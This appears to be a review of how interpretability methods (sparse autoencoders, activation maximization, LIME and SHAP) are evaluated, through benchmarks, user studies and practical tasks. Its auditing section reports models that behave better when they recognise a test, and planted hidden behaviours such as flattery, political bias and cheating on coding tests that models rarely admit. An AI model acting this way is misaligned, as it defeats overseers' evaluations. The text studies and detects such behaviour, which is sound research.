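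With 500 latents set to zero, both scores fell as training went on, which would suggest that an untrained SAE is better. On artificial data, Chanin correlated the scores of 35 trained SAEs and a few controls with how well their dictionaries matched the true directions. At the standard setting of ten latents, the correlation was −0.03 for targeted probe perturbation and 0.65 for spurious correlation removal. With 500 latents, the correlation for spurious correlation removal was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true directions and the true activations, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it did on spurious correlation removal at the standard setting.

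Probing did best, especially a newer version that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Repeating it with another seed changed the score by only about 0.001 or 0.002. However, SAEs that differ in how well they recover the true directions can all score near the maximum. On artificial data, probes allowed to use 16 latents identified single concepts with over 99% accuracy for almost every SAE, although the dictionaries' average cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

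Telling similar SAEs apart is harder, and researchers need to do it when they adjust a design. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each from three seeds. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants: four measures of reconstruction, two settings of the larger probing test, and RAVEL's combined score. On many of the others, a different variant scored best for each seed.

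These results weaken some earlier rankings more than others. Rankings based on spurious correlation removal or targeted probe perturbation have lost their support. On most other tests, a narrow win in a single run may be luck. Large differences, such as the roughly tenfold gap in absorption between BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, are less likely to be luck, although the audit didn't examine the absorption test. Rankings by reconstruction are repeatable, but the tests with planted directions show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still recover those directions poorly.

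The audit also helps to interpret the frozen baselines. Korznikov and colleagues used the probing test with five kinds of concept, on which the frozen decoder trailed the trained SAE by 0.029. Chanin estimates that two single runs of the five-dataset test must differ by 0.035 before the gap can be distinguished from noise. Averaging over three seeds, as Korznikov and colleagues did, lowers that threshold somewhat, but a test this noisy could easily miss a real benefit of training. Chanin does not dispute the frozen baselines and calls the audit complementary to them. Both papers support running the baselines alongside any new SAE, using several seeds, and not treating a high score alone as success.

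### Training again with another seed

SAEs can also be checked without planted answers or a benchmark by retraining them with a different random seed and comparing the features they learn. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations and changed only the random starting values. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on one block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. They also found that features differed across seeds in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several SAE designs.

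Most latents therefore depend on the starting values as well as on the model, but they may still be meaningful. A layer could represent far more concepts than the dictionary has room for, and each run might find a different selection. Runs could also split the same concept in different ways. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's latents as a useful way to break up the activations, but not as a complete list of what the model uses.

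SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity, but TopK was the best design on planted directions. Neither result yet settles which design is more accurate on a real model, because agreement could come from a shared bias and the planted directions may suit TopK unusually well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a related warning that an SAE's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible latents.

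The check takes little effort, given how much people conclude from single latents. If the "straps" latent appears in one of five runs, the claim that the network has a concept of straps needs other evidence, such as a probe or a steering experiment.

### Whether synthetic images take the same path as photos

Geirhos and colleagues tested activation maximization against a known answer by building a small circuit into the image classifier Inception-V1. The circuit detects whether an image is a photo or synthetic with 99.49% accuracy. Its output unit copies a unit that responds to feathers when the image is a photo, and one that responds to donuts when it is synthetic. Activation maximization generates synthetic images, so it draws a donut for a unit that responds to feathers in photos. Manipulating the whole last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

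In a second network, ResNet-50, they added units that stay inactive on every training image and activate only at the extreme activations that synthetic images reach. Activation maximization then produced nearly the same image for all 512 units in one layer, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

Ordinary networks don't contain such circuits, but they might still process synthetic images differently from photos. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in an unmodified Inception-V1, using the units for class labels because the class each one should respond to is known. For each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations for a cat photo and those for another cat photo, a photo of a different class, or the synthetic image for "cat".

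They then rescaled the results so that 1 means as similar as two photos of the same class and 0 means as similar as two photos of different classes. For example, if two cat photos had a correlation of 0.5 in some layer, and a cat photo and an aeroplane photo had a correlation of 0.3, a synthetic cat with a correlation of 0.4 with cat photos would score halfway, at 0.5.

In the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic images scored close to 0. The synthetic image for "cat" was about as similar to photos of pizza as to photos of cats in those layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third. The low-scoring layers include some that earlier work describes as responding to parts of objects, where a useful picture of a cat should resemble a cat. The low scores matter less in the earliest layers, because a synthetic image may well have different colours and edges.

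This is strong evidence against reading these pictures as showing how the network recognizes a cat in a photo, but weaker evidence against activation maximization as a whole, because the check covered only the class units of one network and one way of making the pictures. The result may not hold for hidden units halfway through the network, which have fewer layers before them, or for newer methods such as MACO, which produce more natural images.

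Geirhos and colleagues propose the check for new methods but stress that passing it is not enough. Similar activations don't prove that the same connections produced them. An ordinary photo of a cat can also pass without explaining anything, because it scores about 1 by definition, whether or not it shows which part of a cat the unit responds to. A method that builds pictures with a strong image generator might score well for the same reason. The check is most useful for identifying bad pictures, and choosing among realistic ones requires a different test.

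### What a planted answer assumes

A researcher who builds a test with known answers must choose what form the answers take. Korznikov and colleagues built their activations as sparse sums of fixed directions, the structure SAEs are designed to find. An SAE that recovers those directions can find such structure where it exists, but its success is not evidence that a language model's layers have that structure. A layer might represent some concepts as curves or as combinations of several dimensions, and an SAE would still return a list of single directions.

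Failure on such data is more informative, because the SAE fails even though its main assumption is true. Real layers could be easier than this data in one respect, although Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data could only be harder. They placed their directions at random, whereas a network can arrange its directions during training to reduce interference, as the toy network of Elhage and colleagues did with its opposite pairs and its pentagon. Real layers could be harder in other respects, such as correlated concepts.

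Tests with planted shortcuts similarly assume that the network uses only the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues define the correct heatmap as one that highlights only the tag. Their test for reliance shows that adding the tag is usually enough to change the prediction, but a network could still use the bones in the X-ray as well. A heatmap that accurately showed both would score lower. Planted shortcuts are also strong and in a known place, while a real one may be faint and spread over the whole image, like the background blur that every method detected poorly.

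Researchers can use random baselines without assuming what the answer looks like, but only to evaluate a test, not the network. If a frozen SAE scores as well as a trained one, either training added nothing or the test couldn't detect what it added. To find out which, researchers need a test on which success clearly depends on having the right explanation.

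## Experiments with people who read the explanations

One way to test an explanation is to show it to people and ask them to predict what the network will do. If they predict better than people who saw no explanation, the explanation must have contained something true about the network. Researchers can also ask people whether they like an explanation, which is easier to measure but doesn't show whether the explanation is right.

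### Liking, predicting and finding faults

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe several tasks of this kind. Suppose LIME has given the harness the highest score in the terrier photo. Researchers could ask people:

- which of two explanations of the photo they find better
- what the network will output for a new photo, which is called forward simulation
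- how the "dog" score will change if someone paints over the harness, which is called counterfactual simulation
- whether the network relies on something it shouldn't

Someone can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another. A heatmap that highlights the dog's face looks sensible even if the network ignores faces. People can predict most outputs of an accurate classifier from the photos alone, because the classifier usually gives the correct label, so a high prediction score means little without a control group that sees no explanation. Someone may also correctly predict that covering the harness will lower the network's score for the class without seeing that reliance on the harness as a problem.

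### Choosing the photo that activates a unit

For activation maximization, forward simulation means predicting a unit's activation. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on channels of the image classifier Inception V1. In the main task, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it least. They then chose which of two new photos, one from each extreme, activated the channel more. The reference images were either synthesized with the method of Olah and colleagues or taken from ImageNet.

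| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 people | Nine from each extreme | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second, 23 people | Nine from each extreme | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second, 23 people | One strongly activating image | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

The margins are two standard errors. Guessing gives 50%, and participants in the first experiment scored close to that without reference images. With dataset examples, they were also more confident in their correct answers and about 3.7 seconds faster. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference in the second experiment.

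Accuracy with synthetic images was ten percentage points lower in the second experiment than in the first, so the percentages are less certain than their margins of error suggest. The advantage of dataset examples is more reliable, because it appeared in both experiments and with all four ways of presenting the images.

Some of this accuracy may come from the images that don't activate the channel. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, ran a similar task on two other networks but replaced the strongly activating references with photos from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on the vision transformer ViT-B/32, presumably by ruling out the photo that resembled the least activating references. Borowski and colleagues' participants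 could have done the same, and three of them said that the least activating images were important to their decisions. But this doesn't explain why dataset examples did better, because they also did better when participants saw only strongly activating images.

Because the test uses photos, comparing synthetic images with dataset examples may seem unfair. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural inputs. This is a good reason to show people dataset examples, but it doesn't explain how the examples help. With the earlier photos of dogs on grass, for instance, a participant could correctly choose the new photo with grass without knowing whether the unit responds to the dog.

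### Predicting the effect of covering a patch

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues removed this shortcut in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) by making both options from the same photo. They made two copies of a photo that strongly activates a unit and covered a different square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The task tests the common claim that synthetic images isolate what causes the activation better than photos do.

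The analysis includes 250 of the 323 crowd workers recruited for the experiment, with 50 in each of five conditions. All 250 passed attention checks set in advance. Each person saw only one kind of reference image, or none.

Without reference images, participants were right 60 ± 3% of the time. Synthetic images raised this to 67 ± 4% (the paper's abstract gives 68%). Participants were right 66 to 67% of the time with each of the other three kinds of reference image, which were dataset examples, a mixture of dataset examples and synthetic images, and dataset examples blurred everywhere except the most important patch. All four kinds were significantly better than no reference images but did not differ significantly from one another.

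People can beat chance without reference images because covering the main object often has the largest effect. Someone who always chose the copy that hides less of the main object would score about 63%, only about four points below people who saw synthetic images. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, since the two lead researchers took the same test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers.

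Synthetic images therefore had no clear advantage on the task that should have suited them best. But dataset examples were also no longer ahead, as they had been in the earlier study, probably because participants could no longer choose the photo that looked more like the references. A small difference between the two is still possible, given the margins of three to five points. The fixed square is also crude, because it may cover only part of what drives the unit.

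### Newer synthetic images

Both studies used pictures made with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues. In September 2023, Fel and colleagues ran a similar covering task to test MACO, their method, which fixes the magnitudes of an image's waves. They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. Each participant saw pictures made with the 2017 method, MACO pictures, MACO pictures with a mask that fades out unimportant regions, or no pictures. The units tested were the outputs for 19 labels, such as "broccoli" and "cowboy boot", in three networks.

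Their pilot, with 42 people, shows why the control group matters. One of the two squares often covered only background, and people who saw no pictures still answered correctly 83% of the time. For the main study, the researchers moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

Compared with no pictures, MACO multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.0 with the mask and 2.5 without it. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without pictures would be right about 75% of the time using MACO with the mask, and about 79% without the mask. The older pictures did not help significantly.

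This is good evidence that MACO improved on the older method for units that represent labels, where recognizing broccoli in the picture is enough to know what to look for. It doesn't show that MACO is better than dataset examples, because no group saw any. *VITAL* (2025), a more recent method, also outperformed earlier kinds of synthetic image in its own user studies, but that is an easier test than outperforming dataset examples.

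### LIME, SHAP and misplaced trust

People often use attributions to decide whether to rely on a model, so studies of LIME and SHAP tend to measure trust. In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf was in snow and no husky was, so it learned to label snowy photos "wolf". They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The students were asked whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, both before and after seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions.

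| Students who | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The second row is better evidence for LIME than the first because it shows that students found the fault. However, no group looked at the photos twice without explanations, so some students may have noticed the snow by looking again. The study also didn't include a good classifier, so trust could have fallen because highlighted patches make people suspicious of every model. To show that explanations make trust more accurate, a study has to include both good and bad models and check that people trust the good ones more.

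Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured how well people could predict a model's outputs, as well as their opinions of the explanations. They tested LIME, Anchors and three other methods on film reviews and tabular data, with 32 students who had taken courses in computer science or statistics. In the forward simulation test, participants predicted a model's outputs, studied explanations of other examples, and then predicted again with the explanations hidden. This matters because an explanation can give away the answer. If LIME lists only words that count towards "positive", the reader can tell what the model predicted without understanding the model. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input with its output and explanation, then predicted the output for an altered version of the input.

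Hase and Bansal found that LIME improved people's predictions on tabular data, but saw clear benefits in very few other cases. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them. In a literature review the same year, Borowski and colleagues found only slightly more studies that reported benefits from explanations than studies with inconclusive or negative results.

Professionals can also trust explanations too much. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools, including SHAP, and surveyed 197. Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' plots showed, and the researchers concluded that data scientists over-trust and misuse these tools. High trust among such users would therefore be weak evidence that SHAP had helped them understand a model.

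Turning the scores into prose may make them easier to read, but that also needs testing with people. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier user studies in which participants found stories based on SHAP values convincing. In its own experiment, language models wrote 660 explanations of electricity forecasts, some with access to SHAP or LIME scores and some without, and two language models rated them. Access to the scores significantly improved only the ratings for relevance to experts, and the effect was small. Because the judges were language models, the experiment didn't test whether homeowners or engineers would understand the forecasts better.

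### People who rated SAE latents

In some studies of SAEs, people rate how interpretable a latent seems. For *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowd workers read texts that activate a neuron or latent, described the neuron or latent, and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6 and randomly chosen latents 52.8. Latents that the researchers had identified as part of the model's computation for a particular task scored 62.3 for one task and 81.5 for another. According to the paper, the selection of annotators influenced the results.

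Raters may favour a method if they know which latents it produced. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares a new SAE design with a standard one. Its raters saw latents in random order, without being told which SAE, layer or part of the model each came from. Five raters judged 150 latents from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. Because of a debugging issue, however, raters scored latents from Gemma's attention layers separately, so they knew which part of the model those came from.

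Blinding makes the comparison fairer, but a rating still has no correct answer to check it against. A rater can see a clear pattern in a latent's top examples and be wrong about when the latent activates.

### People who used SAE latents to make predictions

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used a task with correct answers. A rater sees five short texts and has to find the only one that doesn't activate a given latent. Highlighting marks the activating tokens in the other four texts and random tokens in this one. The four activating texts all come from one randomly chosen tenth of the latent's activation range, and the rater isn't told which. The test therefore covers weak and moderate activations as well as strong ones, and it doesn't require anyone to write a label.

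The raters were Paulo and Belrose. On 56 latents from a small language model, they picked out the odd text 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was 78% for the strongest activations and lower for weaker ones. It was above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. They may be better at the test than other people because they designed it, but each question had a known answer, which left less room for bias than in a rating task.

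*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a test of whether people can use the labels its method writes. Three annotators each read labels for 50 latents and chose which of two similar texts activated each latent. With the method's labels, they averaged 43.67 correct answers, or 87%, against 50% for guessing. But one text in each pair activated the latent strongly and the other not at all, so annotators could still choose correctly using a label that fits only strong activations.

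In the largest experiment, Colin and colleagues analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people to SAE latents from six vision transformers. They tested latents to avoid polysemantic neurons. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), their earlier paper, also discusses such neurons. For each latent, participants saw a MACO picture, nine strongly activating photos, and heatmaps showing where the latent was active in those photos. Some participants then clicked where they thought the latent would be active in a new photo, and others described the latent in words.

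The researchers scored each click against a heatmap of the new photo, with 50 for a click at the heatmap's average value and 100 for a click at its highest. The median was 86 for a standard transformer trained on labelled images and 71 for DINOv2, a transformer of similar size trained without labels. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's latents, even though different people's descriptions agreed least for that model. This is further evidence that people's confidence in an explanation is a poor guide to how well they understand it.

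Random clicking also wouldn't score exactly 50. If 70% of a heatmap lies below its average, random clicks score 40 on average. People who saw no explanation would probably score higher than random clicking by clicking on the main object, as the covering task showed. Participants saw synthetic images, photos and heatmaps together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used people to check an automated score of how similar a unit's most activating images are to each other. For each of 1,000 questions, crowd workers compared two sets of images and chose the one that seemed more consistent. Their choices agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. This supports using the score for strongly activating images, but the study didn't test whether people can predict when a unit will be active.

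Apart from Colin and colleagues' experiment, studies in which people make predictions from latents are very small. A study of fifty latents would cover less than 0.1% of a dictionary with 65,536, while language models can score thousands more at little cost. Recent papers often use people only to check the automated judge. For *C²R* (2026), three annotators made predictions for 30 latents and gave the same answer as GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time, although the correlation between their scores was only 0.74. The correlation may be more informative, because agreement can be high when most questions have the same easy answer.

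Paulo and Belrose found a similar correlation, 0.85, between their own accuracy on each latent and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This supports using a language model to rank latents on that task, but people usually scored higher than the model, so its accuracy doesn't directly estimate theirs. Blinded evaluations don't always involve people either. In the one for *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the judges who didn't know which design had produced each latent were language models.

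### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The main results look similar enough to invite comparison:

| Study | Task | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, synthetic images | Choose the more activating of two photos | 82% and 72% | 50% by guessing |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, synthetic images | Choose which of two covered copies activates a unit more | 67% | 60% without references |
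| Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME | Say what a bad classifier relies on | 25 of 27 people | 12 of 27 before the explanations |
| Paulo and Belrose, SAE latents | Find the one text of five that doesn't activate a latent | 65% | 20% by guessing |
| *SAEExplainer*, labels for SAE latents | Choose the activating text of two | 87% | 50% by guessing |

The 65% for SAE latents and the 67% for synthetic images aren't directly comparable, because the first task has five options and the second has two, so guessing would give 20% and 50%. With SAE latents, people covered 45 of the 80 points between guessing and a perfect score, or 56%. With synthetic images, they covered 17 of 50, or 34%. If we start from the 60% that people scored without references, the synthetic-image figure falls to 7 of 40, or about 18%. Paulo and Belrose's study had no group that saw the five texts without highlighting, so we can't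 make the same correction for their result.

Even with the same task, the baseline can change which model ranks as more interpretable. An earlier study rated ResNet-50 above ViT-B/32 on raw accuracy, by 83% to 80%. Colin and colleagues subtracted the scores that people reached with uninformative references, and this reversed the order. ViT-B/32 was about 27 points above its baseline, and ResNet-50 was about 23 points above its own.

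The questions also differ in difficulty, which correcting for guessing doesn't fix. Borowski and colleagues chose photos from opposite extremes of activation, whereas Paulo and Belrose included weak activations. Zimmermann and colleagues compared two versions of one photo, which may differ only slightly in how strongly they activate the unit. The students in the husky study were looking for a fault in a whole classifier, so even a perfect description of one unit or latent might not have helped them.

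A fair comparison of the three families would need a task that all of them could help with, such as finding out why a classifier confuses huskies with wolves. Researchers would randomly assign people to see LIME explanations, SAE latents, synthetic images, dataset examples or no explanation. They would include some classifiers without the fault, and count how many people found real faults and how many reported faults that weren't there.

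## Performance on practical tasks

Even if people learn something true from an explanation, another method might do the same job with less effort. For example, someone who wants a language model to write about baseball could raise the activation of a "baseball" latent, or simply ask the model to write about baseball. To find out whether a method is useful in practice, researchers have to compare it with the simplest alternative on the same task.

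### Steering a model towards a named concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *AXBENCH* on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so each concept already had a latent that was supposed to represent it.

In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it towards a concept. A second language model then gives each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, or zero if any of them is zero.

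Jørgensen and Hansen used the same test and give two examples of its scoring. Asked for "good evening" in French, a model steered towards alcohol correctly answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against heavy drinking. The answer scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gives 1.5 overall. A model steered towards China was asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and wrote a guide to Beijing. The guide got full marks for the concept but zero for the instruction, so its overall score was zero.

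In the detection test, each method scores texts for how strongly they contain the concept. The table shows each method's AUROC, averaged over the four layers. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Method | What it needs | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The concept's name | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Example texts | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Labelled texts | 0.938 | 0.543 |
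| Difference in means | Labelled texts | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | A trained SAE with labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled texts | A trained SAE and labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Labelled texts | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Labelled texts | 0.914 | – |

LoRA trains a small addition to the model's parameters. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduce, learns a single direction for both detection and steering. The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It takes almost no computation, yet it beat the SAE at both tasks. A language model wrote the labelled texts for less than $0.00006 each, so the 144 training texts for a concept cost less than a cent.

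The two SAE rows test different parts of the claim that an SAE has found a concept. The first requires that the latent exists, that its label is right, and that its direction has the expected effect. The second uses labelled texts instead of the label to choose the latent. Detection then rises from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a latent that tracked the concept better than the one with the matching label. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels partly explain the SAEs' weak results. But counting words does almost as well as the second method, scoring 0.914 on the same texts.

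Better labels can't fully explain the steering results, because choosing latents with labelled texts didn't improve steering. The gap between detection and steering is more extreme for the linear probe, which is among the best detectors but steers worse than the SAE.

### The reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that this test was unfair to SAEs. They steered Gemma-2-9B at two layers, using latents they had matched to Stack Exchange tags. For several forums, the overall scores were close to the AxBench LoRA result for this model (about 0.6), though prompting still did better.

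The new study lists choosing a separate steering strength for each latent as one of its changes, because it interprets AxBench as using one strength for all latents. But in the AxBench paper, Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept, so this probably doesn't explain the improvement. The new study did choose the strengths more carefully, using 20 instructions per latent instead of ten.

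A bigger difference is which latents the two studies tested. AxBench sampled concepts from a long list of labels. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag for each forum, from an SAE with about 131,000 latents. Even with their old Neuronpedia labels, these latents steered better than randomly chosen ones. The improvement therefore comes partly from selecting good latents and partly from labelling them better.

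The comparison with LoRA is also somewhat uneven, because Jørgensen and Hansen didn't run LoRA on their own labels but took its score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on their labels than on AxBench's, possibly because a label like "baseball" is easier to write about than a typical Neuronpedia label, and LoRA might well have scored higher on them too.

Their result for the concept score alone is more convincing. On that measure, the gap between steering and prompting almost disappeared, so the selected latents usually push the model towards the topic in their label. The rest of the gap in the overall score comes from steered answers that are less fluent or ignore the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products. They couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well,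 so success may depend on the model or its SAEs.

The judge is another source of uncertainty. For a latent labelled "training", the steered model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", and the judge gave this zero for the concept even though hypertrophy means muscle growth. A trial with students found no clear sign that the judge favours one steering method over another, but it was too small to rule that out.

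The two studies are compatible. In AxBench, steering with a latent picked by its automatic label usually worked poorly. In the reply, a carefully selected minority of latents had roughly the effects their labels describe, which is evidence that those directions play a role in the model's computation. Prompting is still the better choice for someone who only wants text about a topic such as baseball.

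### Detecting a known concept

A language model wrote the texts in AxBench's detection test, which may be why word counts did so well. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 existing classification datasets instead. They expected SAEs to help most where ordinary probes struggle: when labelled examples are few, one class is rare, some labels are wrong, or the test data differ from the training data.

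Probes based on SAE latents performed best on some of the 113 datasets, but almost any reasonable method would win on a few of that many. The researchers therefore used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, first from a set of ordinary probes and then from the same set plus SAE probes. Including the SAE probes brought no consistent improvement. SAEs had also seemed useful for spotting mislabelled data and spurious correlations, but simple methods without an SAE did similarly well.

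Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). The team tested probes on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect. Probes that used only a few latents could fit the training data but did clearly worse on the new kinds of request.

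The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These did worse on new requests than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent. Lost information is a more basic problem than a bad label, because no choice of latents can recover it. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority but did not conclude that SAEs are useless.

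Both studies gave the probe labelled examples of the concept it had to detect. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that SAEs are poorly suited to tasks like this, where the concept is already known. Their argument fits the evidence on detection and steering well. However, the failure of SAEs on known concepts is not evidence that they succeed at discovering unknown ones, which has to be tested separately.

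### Discovering a concept nobody had named

One of the better examples comes from Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they studied language models that had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code. They looked for the latents whose activations had risen most after this training. One of these latents was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering along its direction made an ordinary model give harmful answers, and steering the other way made the altered models behave better.

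Here the researchers got a hypothesis from the SAE and tested it by intervening on the network. They could have computed the average change in activations without an SAE, and steering along that might also have changed the behaviour. But the average change doesn't come with a list of texts that activate it, so it would have been harder to connect with a type of character.

Developers have also used SAEs to examine models before release. For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic looked for latents whose activity on transcripts of its own safety tests had increased over the course of training. Several seemed to respond to fake or suspicious situations. When the researchers suppressed such representations, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so part of its good behaviour probably depended on recognising that the situation was artificial.

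The transcripts had already raised that suspicion, since the model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. The interpretability work added causal evidence, which transcripts alone can't provide. In both cases, researchers reported a success after the fact, so estimating how often SAEs lead to such discoveries would also require counting the failures.

### Looking for planted behaviours

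In *AUDITBENCH*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, making four models for each behaviour and 56 in total. The behaviours include constant flattery and a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models rarely admit to these behaviours when asked.

An agent based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to find out what was wrong with each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The team ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

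When the agent could only chat with the model under investigation, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool has a helper model write the beginnings of many different texts for the model under investigation to complete, so it needs no access to activations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the four kinds of model.

Judging roughly from the published averages, the SAEs' success rate was probably close to the 35.5% that the agent reached by chatting alone. With the five tools that used the models' internals, the average success rate was nearly 7 percentage points higher than with chat alone on one kind of model, almost the same on the second, and 3.5 and 3.8 points lower on the other two. These differences roughly cancel out, so the five tools must have averaged about 35%. One of them, which steers the model towards honesty, reached only 22.3%.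 The other four must therefore have averaged 38 or 39%, and SAEs, which were among the weaker of the four, probably fell below that.

SAEs helped a great deal with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE listed latents related to AI governance and to criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy and noticed the bias. Nobody had told the agent what to look for, so this is the kind of discovery Peng and colleagues have in mind. But the agent found the same behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with each of three other tools, two of which only used prompts.

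In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE output included a relevant latent, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for cheating. The latent identified the topic but didn't show that the model cheated, and many harmless models would also have latents for programming problems.

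The setup may also have limited how much the SAE helped the agent. The tool showed which latents were active at one layer on 50 fixed, general prompts, which may not activate the latents related to a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. The SAE was also trained on the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, before any behaviour was planted, so its dictionary might not contain a direction for anything new. An SAE trained on the altered model, or prompts chosen by the agent, might have worked better.

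A more capable investigator might also get more out of the same list. In an earlier exercise with a single model, three of four human teams found a hidden objective. Their techniques included SAEs and attempts to provoke the behaviour, so the result doesn't isolate the SAEs' contribution.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem isn't limited to planted behaviours. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours of language models and tested how editing the prompt changed them. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted the results no better than agents that only read the transcript. This finding is about such tools as a group and concerns behaviour that already appears in a transcript, where reading the transcript is a strong alternative.

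### Dropping columns with low SHAP values

When people use SHAP to decide which columns to remove from a model, they drop those with the lowest average absolute SHAP values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved with their ring example that this can remove a column the model needs, and a table with eight entries is enough to show how.

Suppose a lender has four branches with equally many applicants. Branches A and C offer only short loans, and B and D offer only long ones. The model gives these scores, with brackets around combinations that never occur:

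| Loan | Branch A | Branch B | Branch C | Branch D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | (−3) | −1 | (3) |
| Long | (−3) | 1 | (3) | −1 |

One applicant at branch A has a short loan and a score of 1. The average score over all real applicants is 0. If the branch comes first, the interventional value function averages the two scores for branch A, 1 and −3, so the expected score falls from 0 to −1. If the loan comes first, the average over the four branches is 0, and adding the branch raises it to 1. The branch's SHAP value is the average of its two contributions, −1 and 1, which is zero.

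The same happens for every real applicant, so the average for the branch column is zero and the loan column gets all the credit. Yet the model needs the branch column to distinguish applicants at A from those at C, because all of them have short loans. Without the branch column, the best guess for everyone would be 0.

If the lender shuffles each column first, half the rows contain combinations such as a long loan at branch A. In that example, the branch contributes −1 or −3, depending on the order in which the features are added, so its SHAP value is the average, −2. The average absolute SHAP value for the branch column rises from 0 to 1, which correctly indicates that the lender should not drop the column.

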